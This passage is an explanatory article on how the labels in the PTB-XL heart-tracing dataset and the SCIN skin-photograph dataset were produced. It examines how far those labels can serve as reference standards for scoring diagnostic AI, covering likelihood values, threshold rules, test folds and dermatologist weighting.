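# How reliable are public ECG and skin-image datasets as the answer key for testing diagnostic AI?

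## What it means to score a diagnostic system against a label

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in medical data, such as a heart tracing or a photograph of a rash, and returns a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible ones. To measure how often it is right, researchers usually run it on old records that already have answers attached and count the matches. For example, a scoring program might give the system a ten-second heart tracing, and the system might return "inferior myocardial infarction", a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart. The program counts that answer as right if the code for inferior infarction is stored with the record and as wrong if it isn't, without anyone going back to the patient to check whether there was a heart attack.

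The label is the diagnosis or finding stored as the answer for one record in a dataset. Anything else stored with the record, such as the patient's age and symptoms or the identity of the doctor who checked the label, is metadata. Two public datasets matter most here. PTB-XL holds 21,837 heart tracings from 18,885 patients, with labels that come mostly from written reports on the tracings (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020, *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*). SCIN, the Skin Condition Image Network, holds 10,408 photographs from American internet users, which dermatologists labelled without meeting the patients (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*).

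A right answer on either dataset mostly means the system agreed with a doctor who looked at the same tracing or photograph. How likely that answer is to be right about the patient depends on how much a tracing or photograph can reveal, which varies a lot between diagnoses.

### What a tracing and a photograph contain

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that a beating heart produces at the skin. The standard version takes 12 measurements, called leads, with ten electrodes on the limbs and chest, as *Wavelet Decomposition-Based Genomic Analysis of the Human Electrocardiogram* explains. Lead I, for instance, is the voltage difference between the left arm and the right arm. Each heartbeat produces a small bump (the P wave) as the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike (the QRS complex) as the lower chambers activate, and a broader bump (the T wave) as the lower chambers recover.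 Doctors look for signs of disease in the shape, height and timing of these waves, according to *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*.

Some diagnoses describe little more than this electrical activity. Atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers fire chaotically, is one of them, and a clean tracing taken during an episode is more or less enough to confirm it. A heart attack, however, is the death of heart muscle from lack of blood, and the voltages are only indirect evidence of that. To diagnose an acute heart attack, the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), the joint criteria of the main cardiology societies, requires evidence of fresh injury to the heart muscle and at least one further item from a list that includes symptoms, new ECG changes and findings on imaging. A patient can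 therefore meet the criteria without any ECG changes.

Cardiologists have at times read too much into ECGs. In the 1980s they classified heart attacks by whether the ECG showed a Q wave, a particular downward deflection, because they thought it appeared only when the damage ran through the full thickness of the heart wall. Over the next decade autopsies did not support this, as *Understanding myocardial infarction* recounts, and cardiologists changed their categories.

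A photograph of skin shows colour, outline and, if the frame is wide enough, location on the body. A doctor working only from the photograph cannot feel the skin, take a sample or ask when the rash began. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* that doctors who label images would normally ask questions or order tests, but instead have to rely on a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain what they see.

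How well doctors can diagnose a skin disease from an image alone depends on the disease. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed physicians 364 images of 46 skin diseases with no other information. Board-certified dermatologists ranked the correct disease first in 27% of cases and in their top three in 38%. These low figures are not general rates, because the researchers chose inflammatory-looking diseases, some of them rare. In the same experiment, 98% of the dermatologists correctly identified acne in an image shown at the start as an attention check. Ward and colleagues argue that many of the everyday conditions in the SCIN dataset, unlike skin cancers, are suited to diagnosis from an image, but they warn that their labels are not equivalent to a clinical diagnosis.

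### Reference standards, from stronger to weaker

Medical researchers score a diagnostic test against a "reference standard". Machine-learning papers call it "ground truth", which makes it sound more certain than it often is. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the target condition, the disease the test is supposed to detect. A "gold standard" would be a reference standard free of error.

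The choice of "best available" reference standard is a matter of professional opinion and depends on the target condition. A cardiologist's reading of the tracing is a reasonable reference standard for atrial fibrillation during those ten seconds, but a poor one for a heart attack. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates diagnostic tests, advises in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that a company comparing its test with something less than a reference standard should report "agreement" and not accuracy. The arithmetic is the same, but "two tests could agree and both be wrong". The guidance also notes that a new test that is better than its comparator will agree with it poorly.

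For most diseases, the usual sources of a reference standard fall into a rough order.

A **laboratory or biopsy result** usually ranks highest because it adds evidence that the tracing or photograph does not contain, but it can still mislead. Doctors detect injury to the heart muscle by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart cells release into the blood. *Advances in Diagnosis and Therapeutic Guidance for Acute Coronary Syndrome* explains that heart failure, sepsis and kidney trouble can raise troponin without a heart attack. Doctors also order such tests selectively. The dermatologists in the experiment by Groh and colleagues would have referred only 28% of cases for biopsy, so a dataset of biopsied patients would leave out most such patients. When only some patients are tested, accuracy figures are biased unless researchers correct for the selection.

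A patient's clinical course over the following weeks exposes many diagnostic mistakes, and the FDA accepts follow-up as part of a reference standard. But treatment can make follow-up less informative. A steroid cream, for example, calms several kinds of rash, so a doctor can't tell from the improvement which one the patient had. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report the time between the test and the reference standard, and any treatment given in between.

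Most conditions have no single error-free test, as Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, and researchers often use a panel of doctors instead. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, a study of a blood test, three physicians reviewed the data from each patient's whole illness. Each chose a diagnosis without seeing the others' choices or the new test's result, and a diagnosis stood if at least two of them agreed. Blinding matters because a panel that sees the new test's result may drift towards it, but it doesn't correct for beliefs that the experts share. Cardiologists in 1985, for example, would presumably have agreed about what a Q wave meant, whether or not they were right. The *Reply to Schouten et al.* (2026), part of a dispute over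 how to classify chronic pain, concedes that the criteria under test and the experts' judgments rested on similar ideas, which may have inflated the agreement between them.

A label from a single doctor reflects that doctor's mistakes and habits. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians read 905 ECGs, a cardiologist reread them, and an expert settled any disagreements. The emergency physicians' readings matched the final ones in 78% of cases overall, and in 66% when the question was whether the ECG showed a major abnormality. Specialists do better than most, but they also make mistakes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, cite a meta-analysis in which cardiologists' median accuracy was 74.9%.

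When a label comes only from the software built into the ECG machine, other evidence should carry most of the weight. *Open Access Integrated Therapeutic and Diagnostic Platforms for Personalized Cardiovascular Medicine* includes the case of a 57-year-old man who reached hospital after 47 minutes of severe chest pain. The machine's report was negative for a heart attack. Repeated tracings over two hours never met the criteria for emergency treatment to reopen an artery, and his first troponin result was 42, barely above the upper limit of 40. An urgent X-ray of his heart's arteries then showed that one was blocked. One case can't show how often this happens, but here a label from the machine would have been wrong, and a label from a doctor applying the standard ECG criteria might well have been wrong too.

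The ranking of evidence for a label depends on the question. No blood test can show whether the heart was in atrial fibrillation at a given moment, so a careful reading of the ECG ranks first for that question.

### The arithmetic of accuracy

The FDA guidance contains a small worked example. A new test and a reference standard both give a verdict on 220 people:

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
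|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 44 | 1 |
| Test negative | 7 | 168 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 44 of 51, or 86.3%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 168 of 169, or 99.4%. Because only 51 people were classed as having the condition, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. The reference standard determines who is counted as having the condition, so its errors affect both percentages. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both also vary with the setting, the kind of patients tested, and how researchers define the reference standard.

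For skin datasets, which have hundreds of possible answers, researchers more often use top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the labelled condition appears among a system's first k answers. Suppose a system ranks its guesses for ten photographs, and the label is its first guess for four of them and its second or third guess for three more. Its top-1 accuracy is 40% and its top-3 accuracy is 70%. Top-3 accuracy counts a match in third place the same as a match in first place, whatever the system ranked above it.

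The remaining measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which applies to systems that give each case a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with a condition score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient at 0.9 outscores all three patients without the condition, and the patient at 0.4 outscores two of them. The positive case therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

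For PTB-XL, Wagner and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for each label and taking the plain average, so that common findings do not dominate the score. This gives rare labels a lot of weight. If the task covers individual diagnoses, second-degree atrioventricular block, with 14 tracings in the whole dataset, counts as much as "normal ECG", with 9,528.

### Wrong labels, ambiguous labels and missing information

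When a system's answer differs from the label, the system may be wrong. But the dataset can also be at fault in three ways, which people who discuss "noisy labels" tend to conflate.

A label error is a label that competent readers would agree is wrong if they looked again. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians read the same set of ECGs and at first gave matching interpretations for only 71% of them. Three of the 88 ECGs they disagreed on showed third-degree atrioventricular block, a complete break in the electrical connection between the heart's upper and lower chambers, which at least one physician had missed. If that physician had been the only reader, the dataset would contain a label error. In a skin-image dataset, a label error could occur when a dermatologist means to choose ringworm from a long menu but clicks the entry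 below it.

Label ambiguity occurs when competent readers reasonably choose different labels for the same record. The largest group of disagreements over the children's ECGs concerned abnormalities of the ST segment and T wave, the part of the tracing after the spike. At least one physician left out such a finding on 34 ECGs, and at least one added it wrongly on 16. The paper counts all of these as mistakes. Some surely were, but abnormality here is a matter of degree, and a fourth physician might have set a different threshold for how far the line must sag. On skin, a red, itchy patch on the wrist could be an allergic reaction or irritation from soap, and two careful dermatologists might disagree about which it is.

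Asking the patient about a new watch strap might settle that second argument, so some of what looks like ambiguity may be missing information. Stutz and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from disagreement alone whether the readers were unreliable or the image did not contain enough information. PTB-XL has a clearer example. It labels 181 tracings "digitalis-effect", a change that a particular heart drug produces, but its metadata has no column for medication. Even if the label is correct, the system has to infer the drug's effect from the shape of a wave, while the patient's doctor could have looked up whether the patient was taking the drug.

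Background of this kind changes how doctors read ECGs, but the size of the effect is less certain. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three cardiologists read 52 ECGs without any clinical history and again three weeks later with it, and changed the diagnosis on 14% of them. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, 19 doctors read 50 difficult ECGs, and their mean accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.2% when the screen also showed key facts from the patient's file. The gain was clear among trainees but not statistically significant among the five cardiologists. The doctors always did the reading with the extra facts second, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

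For skin, Ward and colleagues report that dermatologists could offer a differential diagnosis for 93% of submissions when three dermatologists reviewed them with ten self-reported facts, compared with 59% when one dermatologist reviewed them without any. Because the number of readers and the amount of information both changed, these two figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the information.

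The three faults need different repairs. A second look is enough to correct an error. If the case is truly ambiguous, a second look won't settle it, and it makes more sense to record the range of opinion than to force a single answer. Missing information is the hardest to fix later because it usually requires going back to the patient, which can be hard in a dataset like PTB-XL, whose oldest tracings date from 1989.

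## How the PTB-XL heart tracings were labelled

Staff at 51 sites recorded the PTB-XL tracings between October 1989 and June 1996, on 11 types of device made by Schiller AG. A nurse entered the patient's details, and in nearly every case a cardiologist or the device produced a short written report. Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (the "PTB" in the name), later acquired the collection, turned it into a structured database and made it public in 2020.

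The current release holds 21,799 tracings from 18,869 patients, after Wagner and colleagues removed 38 duplicates from the original. The percentages in their 2020 paper describe the original release.

### The first report

Cardiologists wrote the first report for 67.13% of tracings, and the ECG device generated it for another 31.2%. The remaining 1.67% had no first report. Wagner and colleagues could establish that a cardiologist had confirmed the device's report for only 4.45% of all tracings. Information about human checks is incomplete for another 26.75%. Device reports became more common towards the end of the collection period.

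Each label is an opinion about the tracing, whoever wrote the report. In *Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, the benchmark study that accompanied the dataset, Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) warn that PTB-XL "does not provide any clinical ground truth".

An infarction label in PTB-XL usually doesn't mean an emergency. Wagner and colleagues extracted the stage of each infarction from the report where they could. Of 5,729 entries, 186 are early infarctions and 3,443, or 60%, are of unknown stage. Most of the rest are at or approaching the old stage. A system that does well on these labels has mainly shown that it can recognise signs a cardiologist would attribute to an infarction at some point in the patient's life, which is a different skill from detecting one in progress.

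### From sentences to codes

The PTB team converted each report into codes from SCP-ECG, a standard vocabulary for exchanging ECG data between computers. The mix of languages complicated the work, since 70.89% of the reports are in German, 27.9% in English and 1.21% in Swedish. A report that read "sinus rhythm, left anterior fascicular block" would become the codes SR and LAFB. More than half of the tracings have exactly two codes, though some have many more.

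PTB-XL uses 71 codes. The 44 diagnostic codes name a condition or an overall verdict, such as "inferior myocardial infarction" or "normal ECG". The 19 form codes describe the shape of the waves, such as "inverted T-waves", and the 12 rhythm codes describe the heartbeat, such as "atrial fibrillation". The three counts add up to 75 because four codes, including the "digitalis-effect" code, are both diagnostic and form codes.

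Wagner and colleagues group the diagnostic codes into 24 subclasses and then into five superclasses. Many AI studies use only the superclasses.

| Superclass | Tracings in the current release | Most common code within it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 9,514 | Normal ECG |
| Myocardial infarction | 5,469 | Inferior myocardial infarction |
| ST/T change | 5,235 | Non-diagnostic T abnormalities |
| Conduction disturbance | 4,898 | Left anterior fascicular block |
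| Hypertrophy | 2,649 | Left ventricular hypertrophy |

The totals exceed the number of tracings because one tracing can belong to more than one superclass. This is true of 5,144 tracings, according to the *PTB-XL* page in the documentation for ECGBench, a software package that prepares ECG datasets for testing.

The superclasses are broader than their names suggest and can combine quite different findings. "Myocardial infarction" includes 413 codes for subendocardial injury, damage to the inner layer of the heart wall. "ST/T change" covers signs of poor blood supply, drug effects, salt imbalances and T waves that the reader found unusual but not diagnostic. A system gets the same credit for "ST/T change" whichever of these the patient had, although a doctor would respond to them very differently.

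On the other hand, coarse categories hide some disagreements that don't matter much. For *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (2023), Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran GE Healthcare's widely used commercial program, Marquette 12SL, over the whole dataset and compared its statements with the existing labels. They measured agreement with a correlation that equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. It was 0.89 for atrial fibrillation and 0.63 for infarction of any kind, but −0.02 for anterior infarction. Differences in vocabulary probably explain part of the anterior result. PTB-XL has 2,357 tracings labelled with "anteroseptal" infarction and 353 with "anterior" infarction, while the GE program found 566 and 618. The two sources seem to draw the border between neighbouring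 parts of the heart wall in different places, and merging both codes into one superclass removes that disagreement.

The median correlation over 94 terms was low, at 0.45, but we can't tell from it which side was wrong. The comparison also isn't purely between doctors and a machine, because some PTB-XL labels began as device reports.

A coarse category can also hide a weakness in the system under test. The 2020 benchmark study examined the code "non-specific intraventricular conduction disturbance", a slowing of the signal through the lower chambers that fits none of the named patterns. One neural network had an AUROC of 0.74 for this code. When the researchers grouped the tracings by the network's outputs, its AUROC was 0.91 in one group and 0.59 in the other, where most tracings also had the code for a normal ECG. Grouping by the network's own outputs tends to exaggerate the gap. Even so,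 a tracing can be labelled both "normal ECG" and a conduction disturbance, presumably because the reader thought the slowing was harmless.

### What the likelihood values measure

Each code has a number from 0 to 100 stored beside it, called the likelihood value. For diagnostic codes the number is supposed to convey how certain the cardiologist was. But the cardiologists who wrote the reports did not choose these numbers. Wagner and colleagues derived them from keywords in the text, using a scheme from earlier work at the PTB:

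| Wording in the report | Likelihood value |
|---|---|
| "cannot rule out", "cannot be excluded", *nicht auszuschliessen* (the German equivalent) | 15 |
| "consider", "suggest", "likely", *möglicherweise* ("possibly") | 35 |
| "possible", "maybe", "probably", *wahrscheinlich* ("probably"), *Verdacht auf* ("suspicion of"), *ablaufend* ("in progress") | 50 |
| *Bild* ("picture", as in "the picture of an infarction"), *sonst* ("otherwise") | 80 |
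| "consistent with", *Diagnose* ("diagnosis"), *Zustand nach* ("condition after") | 100 |

Some of these choices are strange. "Likely" gets 35, while "possible" and "probably" both get 50, even though most English speakers use "likely" to express more confidence than "possible". The value can also depend on the language of the report, since the German *möglicherweise* gets 35 but means much the same as "possible". "Consistent with" gets 100, although doctors often use it for a finding that fits a diagnosis without establishing it.

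Wagner and colleagues don't report how many values came from each keyword, so it's hard to tell how much these oddities matter in practice. The conversion code in the 2023 data release, *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset 1.0.1*, also applies this scheme to the GE program's statements, with 35 for "consider" and 50 for both "possible" and "probable".

Nobody has calibrated the numbers against outcomes, although they look like probabilities. If a hundred infarction labels each have a value of 50, we have no reason to expect that fifty of those patients had infarctions.

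There is some evidence that the likelihood values are still informative. For the 2020 benchmark, Strodthoff and colleagues trained ten copies of a neural network from different random starting points and measured how much their predictions varied. The predictions varied less as the likelihood value rose, so the networks tended to differ more on tracings where cardiologists had hedged. The exception was a value of 100, where many predictions varied widely. The researchers suggest that cardiologists were overconfident about findings that seemed obvious. The keyword scheme could also be partly responsible, because it treats "consistent with" as certainty. The networks learned from the same labels, so their behaviour can't confirm that those labels were right about the patients.

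Newcomers are most likely to misread the value 0, which means "no value given", not that the finding is absent. An absent finding has no code in the record. Wagner and colleagues set the value to 0 for rhythm and form codes, because the keyword scheme covers only diagnoses, and for diagnoses with no likelihood information. A programmer who discards every code with a value of 0 would therefore lose all 16,782 "sinus rhythm" labels and all 1,514 "atrial fibrillation" labels in the original release. The PTB-XL+ version of the labels prevents this by changing the value for non-diagnostic codes from 0 to 100.

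### One record under three rules

To score a system, a researcher has to turn these graded codes into yes-or-no answers. Take an invented record:

{IMI: 15, LVH: 50, SR: 0}

IMI stands for inferior myocardial infarction, LVH for left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened main pumping chamber) and SR for sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm. The report behind such a record might have read, "Sinus rhythm. Possible left ventricular hypertrophy. Cannot rule out inferior infarction." Suppose an AI system given the tracing returns LVH as its only diagnosis.

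| A diagnosis counts if | Inferior infarction | Left ventricular hypertrophy | The system's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| its code is present at all | Positive | Positive | One correct, one missed |
| its value is 50 or more | Negative | Positive | Fully correct |
| its value is 100 | Negative | Negative | One false alarm |

The same answer to the same tracing is scored as incomplete, perfect or wrong, depending on a rule unrelated to the patient. Sinus rhythm remains true under all three rules, because the threshold should apply only to diagnoses and not to rhythm codes. If the programmer mistakenly applies it to the whole record, the second and third rules delete sinus rhythm.

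The strictest rule leaves the record without any diagnosis, but the record doesn't count as normal either, because it has no code for a normal ECG. The researcher can drop it from the test or count it as negative for every diagnosis, and has to say which.

The example code that Wagner and colleagues published with the dataset follows the most lenient rule. It looks up the superclass of every diagnostic code on a record without checking the likelihood value, so the invented record would come out positive for both "myocardial infarction" and "hypertrophy". The dataset's official totals use the same rule. In a recount by ECGBench, counting every diagnostic code regardless of likelihood gave exactly the published number for all five superclasses.

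Treating all diagnostic statements alike, however uncertain, is simple, discards nothing, and gives everyone the same labels. But it gives "cannot rule out infarction" the same weight as a firm diagnosis, although a cardiologist who writes "cannot rule out" typically thinks infarction is less likely than not. If the patient has no infarction, the scoring program will mark a system down for correctly leaving it out.

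Other studies have used different cut-offs. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for explaining what ECG models respond to, counted a diagnosis only if its value was at least 80. *ECG Classification Using Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Machine Learning* kept only diagnoses at 100, and also removed records without a diagnosis and those in small subclasses. These steps left 17,011 of the original 21,837 tracings, a loss of 22%.

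A strict rule gives cleaner labels but tends to make the test easier, because many of the tracings it removes are ones the cardiologist found hard. Neural networks also vary more on hedged cases, so removing them could alone raise a system's accuracy by several points. Two published PTB-XL scores are comparable only if both papers used the same rule, and readers often have to check the methods section or the code to find out.

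The effect is larger still when a researcher allows only one superclass per tracing. ECGBench describes a version in which each tracing keeps the superclass with the highest total likelihood. The hypertrophy group then shrinks from 2,649 tracings to 746, because hypertrophy often appears alongside another superclass. In 2,358 tracings, two or more superclasses tie for the highest total, and a fixed but arbitrary order decides between them. ECGBench advises against training on these single labels, and they would make a poor answer key for the same reason.

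### The second check

After the conversion to codes, a second cardiologist reviewed many of the records and could change the codes and likelihood values directly. If a tracing had no first report, this cardiologist supplied the first reading. When the second cardiologist disagreed with the first report, they usually also added a note to it.

According to PTB-XL's web page, up to two cardiologists annotated each tracing. In most cases, the second cardiologist validated the first annotation and did not read the tracing independently. A reviewer may hesitate to overrule a colleague's "inferior infarction", so a doubtful label can survive even when a doctor who hadn't seen it would have written something else. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who work separately.

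The records of this check are also incomplete. Wagner and colleagues have no precise list of the tracings checked and no list of the diagnoses changed as a result. Nobody can therefore calculate how often the second cardiologist disagreed with the first, which would have helped in judging the quality of the labels. The study of schoolchildren's ECGs could report this rate because its physicians read the same tracings separately.

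Because so much information was missing, Wagner and colleagues estimated which records a person had looked at. They marked a record as "validated by human" if it met at least one of three conditions. The database identifies a validating cardiologist for 56.9% of the records. A further 16.18% have no identified cardiologist, but their reports did not come from a device. Another 0.62% qualify because they contain a second opinion. Together these make up 73.7% of the records. The remaining 26.3%, or about 5,700 tracings, have reports that came from a device, and no surviving information shows that a doctor looked at them.

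Wagner and colleagues call this estimate very conservative because a large part of the dataset went through the second check, probably including many of the unmarked records. That seems fair, but the evidence of human involvement is weaker for the 16.18% than for the other records. The database classifies a report as device-generated if it ends with the German words for "unconfirmed report", so the sign of human involvement in these records is that the phrase is missing. If some devices did not print the phrase, or someone deleted it without checking the tracing, a few machine labels would be counted as human ones.

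The PTB-XL team believes that two people reviewed most of the tracings. But because the second review was not independent and left so little record, the team concludes that "one can only reasonably claim a single human validation".

### The test fold

Researchers who train an AI system on a dataset must hold back some records for the final test, because the system can memorise those it was trained on. Wagner and colleagues divided PTB-XL into ten roughly equal parts, or folds. They recommend training on folds one to eight, using fold nine to choose between versions of a system, and saving fold ten for the final score. Fold ten, the test fold, contains about 2,200 tracings.

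The PTB-XL team put all of a patient's tracings in the same fold, so that a system can't score well by recognising a patient from its training data. Their program started with the rarest code and assigned each patient who had it to the fold with the largest shortfall of that code. It then did the same for the next rarest code, and balanced age and sex in the same way. This keeps the mix of diagnoses similar across the folds, although the rarest codes have too few tracings for any method to spread them well.

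The program also kept a patient out of folds nine and ten if any of the patient's tracings lacked the "validated by human" mark. Both folds therefore contain only tracings with the mark, and Wagner and colleagues describe the labels in them as particularly high quality.

Unmarked tracings make up about a third of folds one to eight. A system trained on PTB-XL therefore learns in part from labels that may be the unchecked output of 1990s software, and is then tested on labels that a human has probably seen. This is the right arrangement for testing, though a system that has learned the old software's errors may lose points for them in fold ten. The quality rule may also have made the test fold slightly unrepresentative, because device reports were more common in the later years and fold ten probably has fewer tracings from that time. Wagner and colleagues show that the balance of diagnoses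 and sexes stayed close to that of the whole dataset.

Researchers generally assume that these two folds are of good quality. *RAG-TRACE* (2026), a study of AI-written ECG reports, used fold nine to adjust its model's probabilities and fold ten to test them. It treated the human-validated labels as the reference standard "without additional clinical adjudication", meaning no further expert review. This is normal practice, and the paper is more open about it than most need to be. But at best, the human-validated mark guarantees only that one cardiologist looked at the tracing or at the device's report on it.

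The only direct check of the test fold came shortly before publication, when Wagner and colleagues asked another cardiologist to review a random sample of its tracings. The sample was balanced in the same way as the folds. They write that "these examinations confirmed the annotations", but give neither the sample size nor a figure for agreement. The reviewer, Fatima Lunze, was a co-author of the paper, and they do not say whether she saw the existing labels before forming her own view.

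The missing sample size matters a good deal. Suppose she reviewed 50 tracings and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 6%, or about 130 tracings in the test fold, by a standard rule of thumb (divide three by the sample size). If she reviewed 500 and found none, the upper limit would be 0.6%, or about 13 tracings.

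## How donated skin photographs were labelled

SCIN is often called a "crowdsourced" dataset, which can mean that members of the public donated the images or that they labelled them. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, the labels came from 315 people who classified images of skin lesions in a smartphone app and competed for daily prizes of up to $40. SCIN's contributors donated photographs of their own skin and could pick a broad description, such as "rash" or "growth or mole", from a menu. Dermatologists chose the diagnoses afterwards, so a wrong diagnosis in SCIN is a dermatologist's mistake, although a contributor's account of the symptoms may have influenced it.

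### From a web search to a donated photograph

Ward and colleagues used Google's advertising tools to turn 100 skin, hair and nail conditions into about 3,000 search terms, from "rash pictures" to "mole with irregular border". From March to November 2023, some American adults who searched for these terms on a phone saw a text advertisement inviting them to donate photographs. About 14% of the people who saw it clicked, and 6.4% of those who clicked submitted something. This produced 5,749 submissions in 251 days.

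The advertisement led to a web page that explained the project and asked for consent. Contributors then uploaded or took one to three photographs. The page requested a close-up, a view from an angle and a view from far enough away to show the whole body part. Questions about the contributor and the condition were optional. About half of contributors gave their age, and about 80% said how long the problem had lasted.

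An outside team then covered faces, tattoos and anything else that could identify a contributor. Ward and colleagues removed 118 submissions that were spam or showed no skin condition, 267 duplicates, and 331 that their software flagged as possibly showing children or pornography, which left 5,033 cases in the public release. They did not remove photographs for being blurry or hard to diagnose, so SCIN is closer to what people send than a hand-picked collection would be.

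Google Research's documentation page, *SCIN Dataset*, lists 15 duplicated images that appear 42 times in total. These are too few to change most results, but researchers who split SCIN into training and test sets should keep all copies of an image in the same set.

### Who contributed and what they had

In the journal version of their paper, *Creating an Empirical Dermatology Dataset Through Crowdsourcing With Web Search Advertisements* (2024), Ward and colleagues report that 5,631 of the 5,749 submissions (97.9%) were genuine images of skin conditions. Two-thirds of the contributors who gave their sex were women, and 52% of those who gave their age were under 40. Older people were more likely to click on the advertisement but less likely to submit after clicking. About 21% of people aged 18 to 24 who clicked made a submission, compared with about 9% of those aged 65 or over.

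Most of the conditions were recent and minor. Of the 4,019 contributors who said when the problem began, 54% said it had started less than a week earlier. Dermatologists could offer a differential diagnosis for 2,835 cases, and 89% of these were allergic, infectious or inflammatory. The remaining 44% of the dataset had no usable diagnosis. Long-running conditions are probably under-represented, because people who already have a diagnosis tend to search for treatments rather than pictures of rashes.

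Few of these contributors could have had a biopsy. Many had not yet seen a doctor, and doctors usually treat a five-day-old itchy rash without cutting out a sample. SCIN took its labelling method from an earlier Google project, described in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019). In that paper, Liu, Jain and colleagues note that rashes are rarely biopsied, and that a doctor who can't decide between eczema and psoriasis may prescribe a steroid cream, which treats both.

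Cancers are the main exception, since doctors normally confirm them by biopsy. But malignant and possibly premalignant growths make up only 1.35% of the diagnosed cases in SCIN, or about 38 people. The dermatologists labelled these from photographs too. Some contributors may have had tests later, but outside researchers cannot find out, because the release contains no names and its licence forbids attempts to identify anyone.

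### The dermatologists' opinions

Ten US board-certified dermatologists, with an average of 14.8 years of experience, labelled the cases in SCIN. Three of them reviewed each of the first 750 submissions that included health and demographic information, and one reviewed each of the rest. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) reports that the public release contains 716 of those 750. About 86% of the cases in SCIN therefore have labels from only one dermatologist.

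Each dermatologist judged whether the case could be diagnosed. If so, they chose one or more conditions from a list of 419 and gave each a confidence score from 1 to 5. Descriptions of the dataset differ on how many conditions they could enter. Dolphin and Knowles put the limit at three per dermatologist, while Rao (2024) mentions up to five per contribution in *SCIN*, Google's announcement of the dataset.

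Ward and colleagues then combined the opinions using the aggregation rule from Liu and colleagues. The rule ranks each dermatologist's conditions by confidence. The top condition gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2 and the third 1/3. Conditions with equal confidence each get the average of the weights for the places they occupy, so two conditions tied for second each get (1/2 + 1/3) / 2, or about 0.42. The rule adds up each condition's weights from all the dermatologists and divides by the total for all conditions, so that the weights for each case sum to 1.

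In an invented example, three dermatologists label a photograph of a round, scaly patch on a forearm. Dermatologist A enters eczema with a confidence of 4, and ringworm and psoriasis with 3 each. Dermatologist B enters only ringworm, with a confidence of 5. Dermatologist C enters eczema with 3 and ringworm with 2.

| | Eczema | Ringworm | Psoriasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist A | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
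| Dermatologist B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dermatologist C | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1.92 | 0.42 |
| Final weight | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The top label is eczema, by a very small margin, even though all three dermatologists named ringworm and the most confident of them named nothing else. If C had given ringworm a confidence of 3 instead of 2, C's two conditions would have tied and ringworm would have won by 0.50 to 0.40. An AI system that answered "ringworm" would then be marked right instead of wrong.

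The difference would matter to the patient, because a steroid cream can make ringworm worse. A doctor in a clinic could check a skin scraping for fungus under a microscope, but SCIN's dermatologists had only the photographs and the contributor's answers.

The rule uses confidence only to rank each dermatologist's own conditions, so a single diagnosis entered with a confidence of 1 counts as much as one entered with a 5. A dermatologist who lists three conditions adds 1.83 to the total, while one who is sure of a single condition adds only 1. In the invented case, B had the least influence despite being the most certain.

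Pooling opinions this way still seems better than relying on one doctor. Liu and colleagues found that two panels of three dermatologists agreed on the top diagnosis in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists. But most SCIN cases have only one reader, so there are no opinions to pool. If that reader lists two conditions with different confidence scores, the weights are always 0.67 and 0.33, whether the scores were 5 and 1 or 3 and 2. These weights, like the likelihood values in PTB-XL, look like probabilities, but nobody has checked them against the conditions the patients actually had.

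Many researchers want a single answer per case. *Doctor Approved* (2025), a study of synthetic skin images, used the condition with the highest weight as the label and discarded cases where the highest weight was tied. The invented case would be kept and labelled only "eczema". Researchers can instead keep the full list of weights, which would be sensible when the top two are as close as they are here.

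The original opinions are harder to recover because the release stores the diagnoses for each case in one list, without showing which dermatologist gave which. Dolphin and Knowles tried to separate them by assuming that each dermatologist's entries run from most to least confident, so that a rise in confidence marks the start of the next person's list. They started with 318 cases that all three dermatologists had considered gradable (good enough to diagnose). The method gave a valid split for only 78 of them, and these were harder than average. Outsiders therefore can't reliably match diagnoses to dermatologists for most cases with three readers.

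### Cases the dermatologists could not grade

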